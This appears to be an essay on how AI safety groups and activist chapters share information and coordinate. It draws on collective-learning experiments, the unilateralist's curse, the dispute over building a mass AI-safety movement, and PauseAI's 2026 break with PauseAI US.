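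In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents solving problems with many local peaks. Each agent could change its own solution in small steps, keeping only improvements, or copy a better solution from an agent it was linked to. In a fully connected network, a fairly good solution soon reached everyone, and all the agents then searched around the same peak. When agents could see only those near them, good solutions spread slowly, so different parts of the network kept exploring different peaks. The sparser network did worse at first but better in the long run.

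Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this idea on people in 2012, in 256 web-based experiments. Groups of 16 played a game in which they had 15 rounds to explore a desert map and find hidden oil. Mason and Watts designed the maps to reward exploration, which should have favoured networks that spread information slowly. Instead, among the eight networks they tried, those that spread information quickly did better. Mason and Watts concluded that the earlier simulations had made plausible assumptions about behaviour that real people did not follow. (Zollman's 2025 review lists their study among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, but they reported the opposite.)

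In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) designed an experiment in which people had to behave much as the simulated agents did. They recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians for eight pairs of competitions, seven with groups of ten and one with groups of twenty. Participants chose which variables to include in a predictive model. One problem had 14 possible variables and so 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove a variable or copy someone else's whole model. If a change made the model worse, the software restored the old one.

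In each pair, the fully connected group saw the four best models that any member had found. In the sparsely connected group, each participant saw the models of the same four neighbours throughout. After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69 per cent better than in the sparsely connected groups. By the end, the sparsely connected group's best solution was better in all eight pairs, by an average of 20 per cent. Four sparsely connected groups found the best possible model, but no fully connected group did. If the two designs were equally good, the chance of one of them winning all eight pairs would be 1 in 128.

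Participants in both kinds of group explored equally often, but those in the sparse groups did better because they started from more varied places. This is strong evidence for Lazer and Friedman's mechanism, but only among people who can't accept a temporary setback. An organiser can run a worse course for a term while she works out how to improve it, and so get off a low peak without help from the network.

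### Combining discoveries and taking breaks

Some problems require people to combine discoveries that different groups have made. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) gave 144 students six ingredients and asked them to mix a cure for a virus. Two separate series of discoveries each led to a powerful ingredient, and the best cures needed both ingredients.

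The students worked in groups of six. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures after each round. The partially connected groups were split into three pairs that swapped members twice. No fully connected group found the most complex cures, but 58 per cent of the partially connected groups did, according to Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology*. Students in the fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best, so they tended to follow the same series of discoveries. The pairs took different paths, and the students who moved between them combined the results.

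The task greatly favoured the pairs, since nobody could get the best result without combining two lines of work. Derex and Boyd also warned that small, isolated groups may lose knowledge they already have. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* also lists faster spread and fewer lost innovations among the benefits of dense connections. An intermediate level of connection may work best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) found that knowledge accumulated fastest in its model when the population was neither fully connected nor very fragmented.

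Groups can also vary the timing of their communication. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through all the places on a map. Some saw their partners' solutions constantly, some saw them only in certain rounds, and some never did.

People who never saw one another's answers found the best route more often than people in constant contact, but their average performance was lower. Intermittent contact gave most of both benefits, and solutions improved most when people resumed contact after a period apart. Like constant contact, letting people save and reload their own best solutions raised the average but discouraged exploration. A group that reuses last year's syllabus every autumn could also explore less, even without contact with other groups.

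### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in how people use one another's results explain much of the conflict between these findings. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated both Lazer and Friedman's result and the opposite one by changing only how the agents copied one another. Sparse networks did better when agents copied their most successful contact, and well-connected networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. Copying the best performer can draw a whole group to one early success, while copying the majority requires several people to agree before anyone follows.

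How closely groups should be linked also depends on how much time they have. If Brackbill and Centola had stopped after one round, they would have reported that full connection was better. An organiser with three weeks to plan a march should therefore copy the best plan she can find, while a movement choosing research priorities for a decade has more reason to let its members differ.

The best answer may also change during the search. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, people searched for and tracked a resource in a three-dimensional environment. Being in a group did not automatically make them more successful. They did well when they paid attention to those who were succeeding, but the results also depended on how quickly the environment changed. This complicates the case against copying the best performer. Even if copying narrows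 the search for a fixed answer, it can help people keep up with one that changes, and the right policy on AI may well change over time.

### What student groups should copy

Many AI safety groups share a syllabus, read the same forums and rely on the same funder. The experiments suggest that whether this does harm depends on the question the groups are trying to answer.

Organisers can answer some questions easily. They find out within days whether department newsletters bring in applicants, and within weeks whether free dinners keep people coming. The differences can be large, and one group's experience is often enough to act on. Groups gain almost nothing by hiding such results from one another, and they lose a great deal if each has to learn separately that half the participants will drop out of its technical course. Derex and Boyd's warning about isolated groups losing knowledge is especially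 relevant here because leaders graduate every few years and take what they learned with them.

It is much harder to find out which syllabus leads more people into useful careers. Suppose one syllabus leads 10 per cent of participants into the field and another leads 15 per cent, and one group teaches each syllabus to 50 people. The worse syllabus will produce more entrants nearly one time in five. If every group then adopts it, they will have made the same mistake as Zollman's four researchers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the groups would need nearly 700 participants on each syllabus. That would take about 14 groups per syllabus, each teaching 50 people a year, and the career results would take years to arrive.

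No single group could settle the question, so the groups would have to pool their records. Pooling only helps if enough groups are still teaching each syllabus. Rosenstock and her co-authors' remedy fits this case better than cutting links does. Some groups could agree to keep an unfashionable syllabus for three years and publish their results, with no one switching until there was enough data. Meanwhile, they could still compare notes on dinners and newsletters.

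Reducing contact between groups might do little to make their beliefs more varied. In Zollman's model, agents start with random beliefs, and a sparse network preserves the differences between them. Student organisers who have taken much the same introductory course start with similar beliefs, so they would probably go on teaching the same things even if they stopped talking to one another. Variety would have to come from groups that start with different assumptions, perhaps because their founders came from a trade union or a public health department.

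### Early thinkers and deference

William MacAskill worries that the views of EA's early, influential thinkers will become fixed. Those thinkers are probably wrong about something important, and if their views become the movement's default, its members will find it much harder to correct the error. Newcomers who disagree are also more likely to leave, so agreement grows over time even if nobody has produced a new argument. MacAskill thought that centralisation might make this worse, and cited Max Planck's remark that science advances one funeral at a time. He mentioned recent evidence that Planck was right, but had not checked it.

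Deference can fix a view in place even when everyone behaves sensibly. In a 2025 review, Zollman explains this with a bag of mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out or outweighs your evidence. The second person's "red" is slight further evidence for red. You therefore say "red", as does everyone after you, and nobody learns that you drew two blues. Laboratory groups playing this game waste information much as the theory predicts, although some people stick to their own evidence, which helps those after them.

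Similarly, a student who reads that ten respected researchers expect catastrophe can't tell whether all ten examined the evidence or two did and eight trusted them. It would help if people said which views they had worked out themselves and which they had borrowed. Organisers could also ask participants to write down an opinion before the discussion starts, so that the first confident speaker doesn't settle it.

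Well-connected people can have too much influence on what a group believes. In two experiments covered in Zollman's review, group estimates leaned towards the initial guesses of members with more connections. Such people should have more influence only if they are also more reliable, and an early EA thinker may have a large audience partly because she arrived first. A wish to fit in can also split a community instead of producing a single orthodoxy. In the model in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), agents prefer to do what their neighbours do, and the community can end up permanently divided in both belief and action. Members of each camp may then find their view confirmed by everyone they know.

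There is a case for some deference, because early thinkers may have spent years on questions that a newcomer has considered for a week. A club that reopened every question each September would also make little progress through its syllabus. MacAskill himself wanted EA to celebrate people who reach unusual conclusions, as long as their actions are clearly harmless.

In Brackbill and Centola's experiment, the fully connected groups settled too early because everyone saw the same short list of winners. The funder can do more than any club to prevent this among AI safety groups. If it praises its most successful grantees and asks applicants to resemble them, it gives every group the same short list. It could instead reserve some money for groups that try something different, and promise not to judge them until enough of their members have had time to find jobs.

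## When one group's action can harm the rest

Some of a group's decisions have spillovers, meaning that they affect the reputation, safety or success of groups that had no part in them. If a campaigner gives a senator a false statistic, the senator's staff may stop taking calls from anyone who worries about AI. A club that chooses a bad syllabus, by contrast, mostly wastes its own members' time. Nobody in a loose association can prevent such harm to other groups, and the risk grows with the number of groups, even when all of them are careful and well-meaning.

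### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take an action alone, the person who rates it most highly effectively decides for everyone, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated it. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

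In their model, *N* groups each consider an action whose true value to the common good is *V*, whichever group takes it. Nobody knows *V*. Each group's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of σ. A group acts if its estimate is above zero. When the action is harmful, a single group correctly holds back with probability Φ(−*V*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. All *N* groups hold back with that probability raised to the power *N*, so

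chance that someone acts = 1 − Φ(−*V*/σ)^*N*

Suppose *V* is −1 and σ is 1. One group on its own would take the harmful action 16 per cent of the time, even though no group in this example is selfish, reckless or biased. The chance that at least one group acts is 58 per cent with five groups and 82 per cent with ten. A single group can do little to reduce this risk. If one of the ten resolves never to act, the risk falls only from 82 to 79 per cent.

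If the five groups vote and follow the majority, at least three have to make the same mistake, and the risk drops to about 3 per cent.

The reverse problem occurs when every group has a veto, because a single group that mistakenly judges a good action harmful can block it. With *V* at +1, all five groups approve only 42 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

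| Rule for five groups | Harmful action (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Good action (*V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any group can act alone | 58% | over 99% |
| One chosen group decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Every group must agree | under 1% | 42% |

AI safety groups work under both extreme rules. Any group can stage a stunt on its own, while a joint statement may need every partner's approval. The network may therefore produce too many rash stunts and too few good joint statements, even though its members judge both equally well. Majority rule does best in the table because approving a bad proposal is counted as just as harmful as rejecting a good one. If the action might do irreparable damage, a veto could be worth having even though it blocks more than half of the good proposals.

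### Remedies that need no headquarters

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone, or block others alone, should do so less readily, just enough that the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely. They describe three ways to achieve this.

The simplest safeguard is to share information before deciding. If the five groups average their estimates, many of their errors cancel out, and the harmful action goes ahead only about 1 per cent of the time. This needs no central body if the groups know one another. For example, an organiser planning a stunt outside a parliament can first ring the policy group whose bill is being considered there. But she can't consult people she doesn't know about, and some secrets are too dangerous to share. People may also still disagree after hearing everything.

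An organiser who can't consult anyone can still correct her own judgement by asking what the action would be worth if her estimate were the most favourable, since her decision makes a difference only in that case. In one worked example, where good and bad actions are initially equally likely, each of two groups should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. If four groups follow this rule, the chance that they take the harmful action described earlier falls from 50 to 9 per cent, and the chance that they take the good one is still 94 per cent. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* uses this kind of reasoning to show that whether the curse afflicts independent agents depends on how they reason.

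Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that few people could do this calculation. It also depends on a guess about how many others could act, and it is easy to misuse in a do-ocracy. The inaction of twenty other groups is strong evidence against a stunt if they considered and rejected it, but it is no evidence if the idea never occurred to them.

Under the third remedy, people keep their own beliefs but let the group decide what they do. They can vote, follow an existing rule or let one member decide. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines. Local groups could do the same with a disputed tactic, provided most of those able to use it joined the agreement.

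When groups can't hold a vote, each can estimate how a majority would vote and act accordingly. This is practical when opinions are already public, as in a long forum discussion. It works less well when people assume others agree with them, but it should still restrain enthusiasts who know their view is unusual.

Whether a vote is real or imagined, the groups have to decide who takes part. Groups that rejected a tactic may never have acquired the means to use it, so a vote among only those who could use it leans towards going ahead. People the action would affect also have a claim to be heard. A group that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weaker claim, because it is asking others to abide by a result that it won't abide by itself.

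### When groups make the same mistakes

Local groups that read the same forums won't make independent errors. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas note that people in real cases often have overlapping information, and that majority voting can still work when there is some correlation between voters. Suppose each of the five groups is as fallible as before, but part of its error comes from a source they all share, such as an essay that misled everyone.

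| Share of the error's variance that is common | At least one group takes the harmful action | A majority favours it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
| Half | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

When groups share the same errors, they behave more like a single group with one opinion, which weakens the unilateralist's curse but also makes consultation less useful. If an organiser's plan is approved by four friends from the same introductory course, their approval is weaker evidence than she thinks. She would do better to ask a union organiser or a legislator's assistant, even if they know much less about AI.

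Voting doesn't correct a bias that most voters share. Campaign groups probably attract people who already think campaigning works, and technical groups attract people who doubt it. A group of either kind that polls only its own members will tend to confirm what it already believed.

### The cost of holding back

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with clearance to read them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own principle, and admit that the world might not be better off if everyone had always followed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on that admission to criticize their paper.

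"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives two replies to the objection that mavericks have often been right. People may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget those who did harm. And if people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, the curse would have pushed them back towards the right amount of independence. The second reply limits where the principle of conformity applies today, because a network whose members are already timid would do worse by adopting it.

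MacAskill's account suggests that effective altruism has some of that timidity. He described the norm in 2023 as one where people should ideally go ahead with a project if the median estimate of its expected value, among those who assess it, is positive. He wasn't sure how often people followed this rule, or how well such simple models describe real decisions. He also thought fear of unilateralism sometimes spread to cases where it made no sense, so people left useful things undone because they felt they weren't "allowed" to do them.

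The unilateralist's curse applies only where a mistake would hurt other groups, and it matters most where they couldn't undo the damage. It gives a student no reason to seek approval before starting a reading group or rewriting a syllabus. If the norm requires her to ask anyway, it wastes her time and discourages experiments that other groups could learn from.

### The case against a mass movement

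The dispute over whether to build a mass movement on AI risk resembles the unilateralist's curse. Any group can start recruiting the public, and policy organisations that think this is a mistake can't stop it but would share the consequences. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht urged funders and established organisations to dissociate themselves from the effort.

He starts from the fact that nobody knows much yet about which AI policies will work. Useful demands change as the technology does, and a limit on computing power that made sense for one generation of models may be unworkable for the next. Experts can change their demands quickly, but members of a mass movement often see a new demand as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could see from road deaths whether they were succeeding, but there is no such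 measure for the risk of extinction.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who want AI regulated aren't thinking of extinction, so organisers would have to recruit them by appealing to their worries about jobs or the environment, or their dislike of technology companies. Those concerns are easier to campaign on and could soon dominate the movement's agenda.

Leicht's third argument is that activists lose credibility when a funder organizes them. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and Leicht thinks public opposition helped because it was evidently genuine. In his view, politicians don't much care about the votes of 5,000 activists, but they treat the activists as a sign of what many other voters think. If they learn that a funder assembled the 5,000, they will ignore them and perhaps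 discount real public concern as well. He adds that officials will blame careful policy groups for protesters' excesses, especially when both take money from the same sources.

Leicht would prefer separate organisations that each speak for a particular constituency on a particular issue. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. A narrow group has less room to stray from its purpose, and its mistakes are less likely to discredit AI safety as a whole.

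### The case for building one

da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, start from a conversation with a politician. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI in February 2026 that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. They think many politicians are in her position. The experts have persuaded them, but they would pay a political price for acting and gain nothing from voters. An organised constituency would change that, and it has to exist before a crisis creates a brief chance to pass laws.

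They regard the pause as a means to an end and say they would support a better policy if one appeared. Until then, they think a movement needs one simple demand, and that policy organisations can handle the details. They also expect a precise demand to make the movement harder to take over. To prevent drift, PauseAI requires its chapters to accept a common mission and message, and it deliberately distances itself from general hostility to AI. Fournes, its chief executive, said while seeking ten times the money that he was more than 80 per cent confident PauseAI could use it to build, in under two years, a large, effective movement that keeps to its aims.

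In the comments, one reader pointed out that the American government had banned Fable, an AI model, without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency, but replied that one executive can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly. Another reader supported the strategy but hadn't donated, because PauseAI's global organisation doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies develop the most advanced systems. That reader guessed that a treaty was about three times as likely to go through if American rather than Australian policymakers proposed it, but admitted to having no evidence for the figure.

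### What moves people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, is sympathetic to a mass movement on AI but has found weaknesses in the present one. *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes civil society's response to AI as small, concentrated in the Global North and divided between people who want to address present harms and people who fear extinction. Rogers told Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the climate movement can contain many kinds of group because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She wondered whether AI groups could ever agree on a comparable goal and suggested that they meet regularly to look for one.

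In March 2026 the Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about various AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* reports that the Lab's research also found autonomous weapons caused the most concern and were therefore the most likely issue to prompt protest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and similarly found that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work in campaigning, so they know the subject but also have a professional interest in better messaging.

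It is easier to say you would act after reading a text than to give up a Saturday. PauseAI's sign-ups rose sharply in the week when a departing Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone, which suggests that fear of extinction motivates some people. Both findings could be true if extinction recruits a small number of committed volunteers while other issues attract larger crowds.

If so, the research suggests that AI could bring large numbers of people onto the streets, as PauseAI hopes, but that most of them would come for other reasons, as Leicht predicted. PauseAI now uses fear of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophe. A director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

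Nobody has shown that people who join over present-day harms change their priorities later. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who came to the February 2026 march in London over such harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. An attendee replied that nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand, and extinction appeared in the assembly's summary because people who already feared it had raised it.

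### What would settle the dispute

The October 2026 walkout weakened part of Leicht's case by showing that a broad movement against AI will form whether or not AI safety groups build one. Its national demand didn't mention extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First had argued in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that groups without an organised constituency will have their concerns left out. Leicht could answer that AI safety groups should still keep their distance, since the walkout soon attracted accusations of astroturfing and of links to effective altruism, much as he had warned.

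Both sides accept that a movement can drift, that experts should work out the policies, and that politicians look to activists for signs of what other voters think. They disagree about whether organised pressure makes those signs more or less convincing. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points out that hardly any major AI safety organisation has tried activism or coalition-building, so past results can't settle the disagreement.

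An experiment could test whether campaigning wins MPs' support. PauseAI, which already has a tool for emailing representatives, could campaign in a randomly chosen half of Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies, then count how many MPs in each half sign a public statement. If 10 per cent signed where it did not campaign and 18 per cent where it did, a trial of that size would probably detect the difference. To test Leicht's fear about credibility, researchers could show legislators' assistants identical letters from voters and tell half of the assistants that a funded organisation had arranged the letters.

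The two sides also disagree about whether rules can keep a movement to its message. PauseAI could test this by asking recruits what worries them most when they join and again a year later, including those who have left. Leicht is wrong about drift if concern about extinction spreads among people who joined over jobs, and probably right if the people who fear extinction leave. A third disagreement is whether outsiders can tell AI groups apart. A survey could test this by asking assistants to rate a policy organisation after reading about another group's protest.

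These studies would take a year or more, and campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years won't wait for the results. The principle of conformity wouldn't settle the argument in the meantime either, because the outcome of a vote depends on who votes. Campaign groups would vote to build a movement, and policy organisations that fear for their reputations might vote against it. If funders decided instead, the choice would rest with a few people who rely on many of the same sources, and requiring them all to agree would give each one a veto.

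## Chapters that share a name, and how PauseAI split

Outsiders are most likely to blame one group for another's conduct when they share a name. A new chapter takes that risk because the name brings recruits, advice and materials that it would otherwise spend years acquiring. The arrangement broke down at PauseAI around the start of September 2026, when the global organisation told volunteers that it no longer endorsed the leaders of PauseAI US.

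### What the name brings

PauseAI UK's leaders count the name among their most important assets. Someone who has just become worried about AI searches online for a way to help and finds PauseAI, so alarming news brings in volunteers without advertising. The name also states the main demand, so a chapter would find it awkward to settle for something weaker.

New volunteers also get help. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, by da Rui and Fournes, one of the founders of PauseAI Australia recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and then going into a meeting badly prepared. The chapter now shares sample emails and compares the replies, and an experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting. The founder said PauseAI Global's advice and materials had helped the small chapter.

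Chapters can also catch each other's mistakes. A director of PauseAI Australia took a volunteer's idea for ethical investment guidelines to a meeting of national representatives. Within minutes, someone from another country who had campaigned on climate warned that AI companies might get around the guidelines with a sham self-regulation scheme, and gave examples from greenwashing. A group working alone might have learned this only after publishing the guidelines.

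Chapters that share a name also share credit and blame. In September 2025 PauseAI's global newsletter listed among the movement's achievements the calls that American volunteers had made to their senators before the 99–1 vote on state AI laws. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a volunteer's post about the break, one reader said they had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of what the American group did locally. Another had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought the whole organisation endorsed the methods of Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. These are only two people, but they read a forum where people discuss such disputes at length. A passer-by handed a leaflet is even less likely to know that PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate.

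The risk from sharing a name grows with the number of chapters. Suppose each of 17 chapters has an independent 3 per cent chance of a scandal in any year. If they share a name and the public blames every chapter for any scandal, each chapter's chance of being blamed in a given year rises from 3 per cent to about 40 per cent.

A shared name also gives a chapter a reason to take risks. Suppose a harsh campaign wins one chapter 20 volunteers but makes each of the other 16 chapters lose two. The network has 12 fewer volunteers, but the chapter that ran the campaign has 20 more and may well do it again. A motorway restaurant in a chain has a similar reason to cut corners, since few of its customers will come back to that branch anyway.

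### What an affiliation agreement has to settle

An affiliation agreement is a contract that sets the terms on which a chapter may use the shared name. Volunteers who trust one another may feel silly writing one, but they will find it much harder to agree on terms once they have fallen out.

| Term | What the parties need to decide | What can happen if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Who owns it in each country, and who may license it | Two rival groups recruit under one name |
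| Tactics | What chapters may do, and whether the rules cover leaders' personal posts | Each side accuses the other of breaking a rule it never accepted |
| Money | Who raises it, who spends it and who answers for debts | A chapter loses its staff when the centre runs short |
| Members' data | Who holds contact details and who may write to whom | Both sides write to the same volunteers, or one loses touch with them |
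| Leaders | Who appoints and removes them | The centre can condemn a leader but can't replace her |
| Exit | Notice, accounts, property and use of the name afterwards | The parties separate but the public doesn't notice |

Rules on tactics are easiest to apply when they concern the law. Elmore enforced such a rule when Stop AI's two founders wanted to protest illegally. "I kicked them out," she told Fortune. Tone is much harder to regulate, because nobody can write a complete list of insults, and a leader's followers may not distinguish between her personal account and her organisation's. Chapters could instead agree on who will settle disputes over tone, such as a panel drawn from three other chapters, and how quickly.

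When groups agree to share a name, the terms for leaving are what they are most likely to omit. A simple rule would require whoever leaves to give up the name within three months, and both sides to send supporters the same agreed message. But if the centre can expel chapters at will, it could use this rule to threaten any chapter with the loss of its name. Requiring two-thirds of the other chapters to approve an expulsion would weaken that threat, but it would also slow the removal of a chapter that was doing real damage.

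Effective altruism has no such contract because nobody owns its name. So a student can start an EA group without a licence and can't lose the name in a quarrel. But if a club behaves badly, nobody can credibly tell a journalist that it has left the movement.

That suits reading groups better than it suits a campaign with one demand. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay pointed out that politicians in the American civil rights era knew which leaders to call to find out what would satisfy the movement. PauseAI Germany has a lobbyist politicians can contact, and its co-lead said he would take sufficiently important press and policy questions to PauseAI Global. Arrangements like these require some control over who speaks for the movement.

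### PauseAI acquires an executive

PauseAI tightened that control between 2025 and 2026. The left column below is based on PauseAI's 2025 description of its structure, and the right column is based on the one it published in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | National groups responsible for strategy in their own countries | Executive team sets strategy; chapters adapt it |
| Joint campaigns | National leaders meet regularly to coordinate | Executive team chooses themes after consulting chapter heads |
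| Central work | Volunteer teams, each with its own leader | Three volunteer teams, each answerable to a paid member of staff |
| Formal advice | No standing council described | Invitation-only Advisory Council, which meets monthly |

The executive team consists of the chief executive, Maxime Fournes, an organising director and a communications director. A board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but stays out of daily business. Members of the Advisory Council, all experienced volunteers, may argue against a proposal but must respect the executive's decision once it is made, a principle PauseAI calls "disagree and commit". PauseAI also takes feedback through an anonymous form.

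With a grant from the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI advertised four paid jobs in September 2025, including the leadership of its British and French chapters. Under the 2026 structure, it pays the directors of chapters it considers strategically important. Volunteers or the chapter's own employees lead the other chapters. PauseAI Global can stop paying the directors it funds, but it lacks this leverage over leads paid by someone else.

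The charter PauseAI Global (2026) adopted on 26 March describes PauseAI as a federation whose members share a mission, values and message and have "significant local autonomy". Local groups can be informal, but a new one needs approval from its country's chapter lead or the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. To become a chapter, a group must show it can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team together and uphold PauseAI's standards. It then gets more help and takes on more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

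PauseAI's strategy has become more centralised, but its fundraising has become less so. PauseAI Global previously paid for much of the national chapters' work, but the chapters are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money. This protects them if PauseAI Global runs out of funds, but it also weakens PauseAI Global's influence, because a chapter that pays its own staff can more easily ignore a campaign theme it dislikes.

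### What PauseAI UK decides for itself

A PauseAI chapter could be registered as a company without being independent. PauseAI UK became a company on 28 December 2023, and PauseAI US followed in California within four weeks. But PauseAI UK remained a division of PauseAI Global, which paid its staff and other expenses, while PauseAI US raised its own money and ran itself. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore described herself as the founder of PauseAI US and listed its own directors of operations and organising. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she projected a budget of $440,000 for the year, roughly three times what PauseAI UK spends.

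Even as a division, PauseAI UK did much that only a British group could do. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. It then proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety. Before the debate took place in December, it sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. In 2026 it sought amendments to a cybersecurity bill, including one that would create a way to tell the UK AI Security Institute about attacks that use AI in new ways. It also began campaigning for a law on AI companies' liability. PauseAI UK has its own online platform for volunteers and starts local groups in cities with enough enthusiasts. Those groups give a standard talk, lobby their MPs and bring people to protests.

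It takes its main demand from PauseAI Global, which wants an international agency to decide when companies may safely develop more powerful systems. It relies on specialists such as MIRI for the wording of a treaty. It has also run conferences called PauseCon in London and Brussels on PauseAI Global's behalf. After the London conference, volunteers from PauseAI Germany organised a petition that 150 German professors signed.

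PauseAI UK depended on PauseAI Global mostly for money, and the subsidy was due to end in June 2026. By that month, the UK chapter's leaders had raised about £5,000 from individuals, against costs of about £100,000 a year. The chapter has gained the right to decide its own future, but it can barely afford to operate.

The federation also gives chapters a way to complain about one another. Someone who attended the London march in February 2026 commented on da Rui and Fournes's essay that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned extinction, and that the British campaign's messages to MPs seemed to avoid it too. One of PauseAI Australia's founders replied that a colleague would raise this at the federation's next meeting. Nobody at the meeting could dictate what British speakers say, but the British chapter would hear the criticism from people who want it to succeed.

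### How the break happened

PauseAI US stayed outside this arrangement. By June 2026 it was working with the other chapters only informally, although most of the public had no way of knowing that. The main steps towards the break were these:

- **January 2024.** PauseAI US registered as a nonprofit corporation in California, with Elmore as its contact.
- **March 2026.** PauseAI still listed Elmore among its national leaders, and gave PauseAI US as its example of the national organisations in its network.
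- **April 2026.** PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington. Elsewhere in the same month, someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, and reporters questioned groups with "pause" or "stop" in their names.
- **After the attack.** In PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, the global organisation condemned the violence and described its community as open, respectful and welcoming.
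- **Summer 2026.** While appealing for money, da Rui and Fournes told readers that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach".
- **Around the start of September 2026.** Fournes emailed volunteers to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The exact day is uncertain, but readers were discussing the email by about 4 September.

The wording left some room for reconciliation. PauseAI Global rejected the current leaders but not the American volunteers, and said it looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

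PauseAI US does not seem to have published a formal reply, so this account of its side relies on what Elmore and a member of her staff said in other exchanges.

Many supporters first read about the split in mid-September, in a report by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He called it acrimonious and said he sided with PauseAI Global. He considered the Americans "hostile and annoying" but not monsters. He didn't explain the dispute, so readers learn little from his verdict beyond which side one influential writer preferred.

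### What they disagreed about

In his email, Fournes ruled out attacks on people's character, which he considered incompatible with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. He wanted campaigners to criticise what people do, and argued that a broad, lasting movement couldn't rely on shaming. Elmore has written that "it's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them", and that there is no right way to deliver this criticism because the people who need it don't want to hear it. According to one of her critics, she also argues that polite objections are too easy to ignore in an emergency, that an angry confrontation can start to change someone's mind, and that public criticism brings in donations and recruits.

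da Rui and Fournes's essay helps to explain why tone matters so much to PauseAI Global. They borrow a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought that a lasting movement needs four roles. Citizens make concern about an issue seem normal, change agents organise them, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda. da Rui and Fournes see PauseAI as a change agent and think it would lose credibility if people took it for a rebel. By the same scheme, though, the movement needs rebels. Moyer's theory is therefore a better argument for giving Elmore's organisation another name than for asking her to stop.

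Several readers who disliked Elmore's methods thought PauseAI Global's rule went too far. They said that a person's actions are good evidence of character and that people who work together have to be able to discuss whom they can trust. One reader suggested that organisations state only what they can check, such as a company's retreat from a published safety commitment, and leave judgements of character to individuals. This would suit a federation well, because chapters in 17 countries can agree on what a company promised but are unlikely to agree on its chief executive's character.

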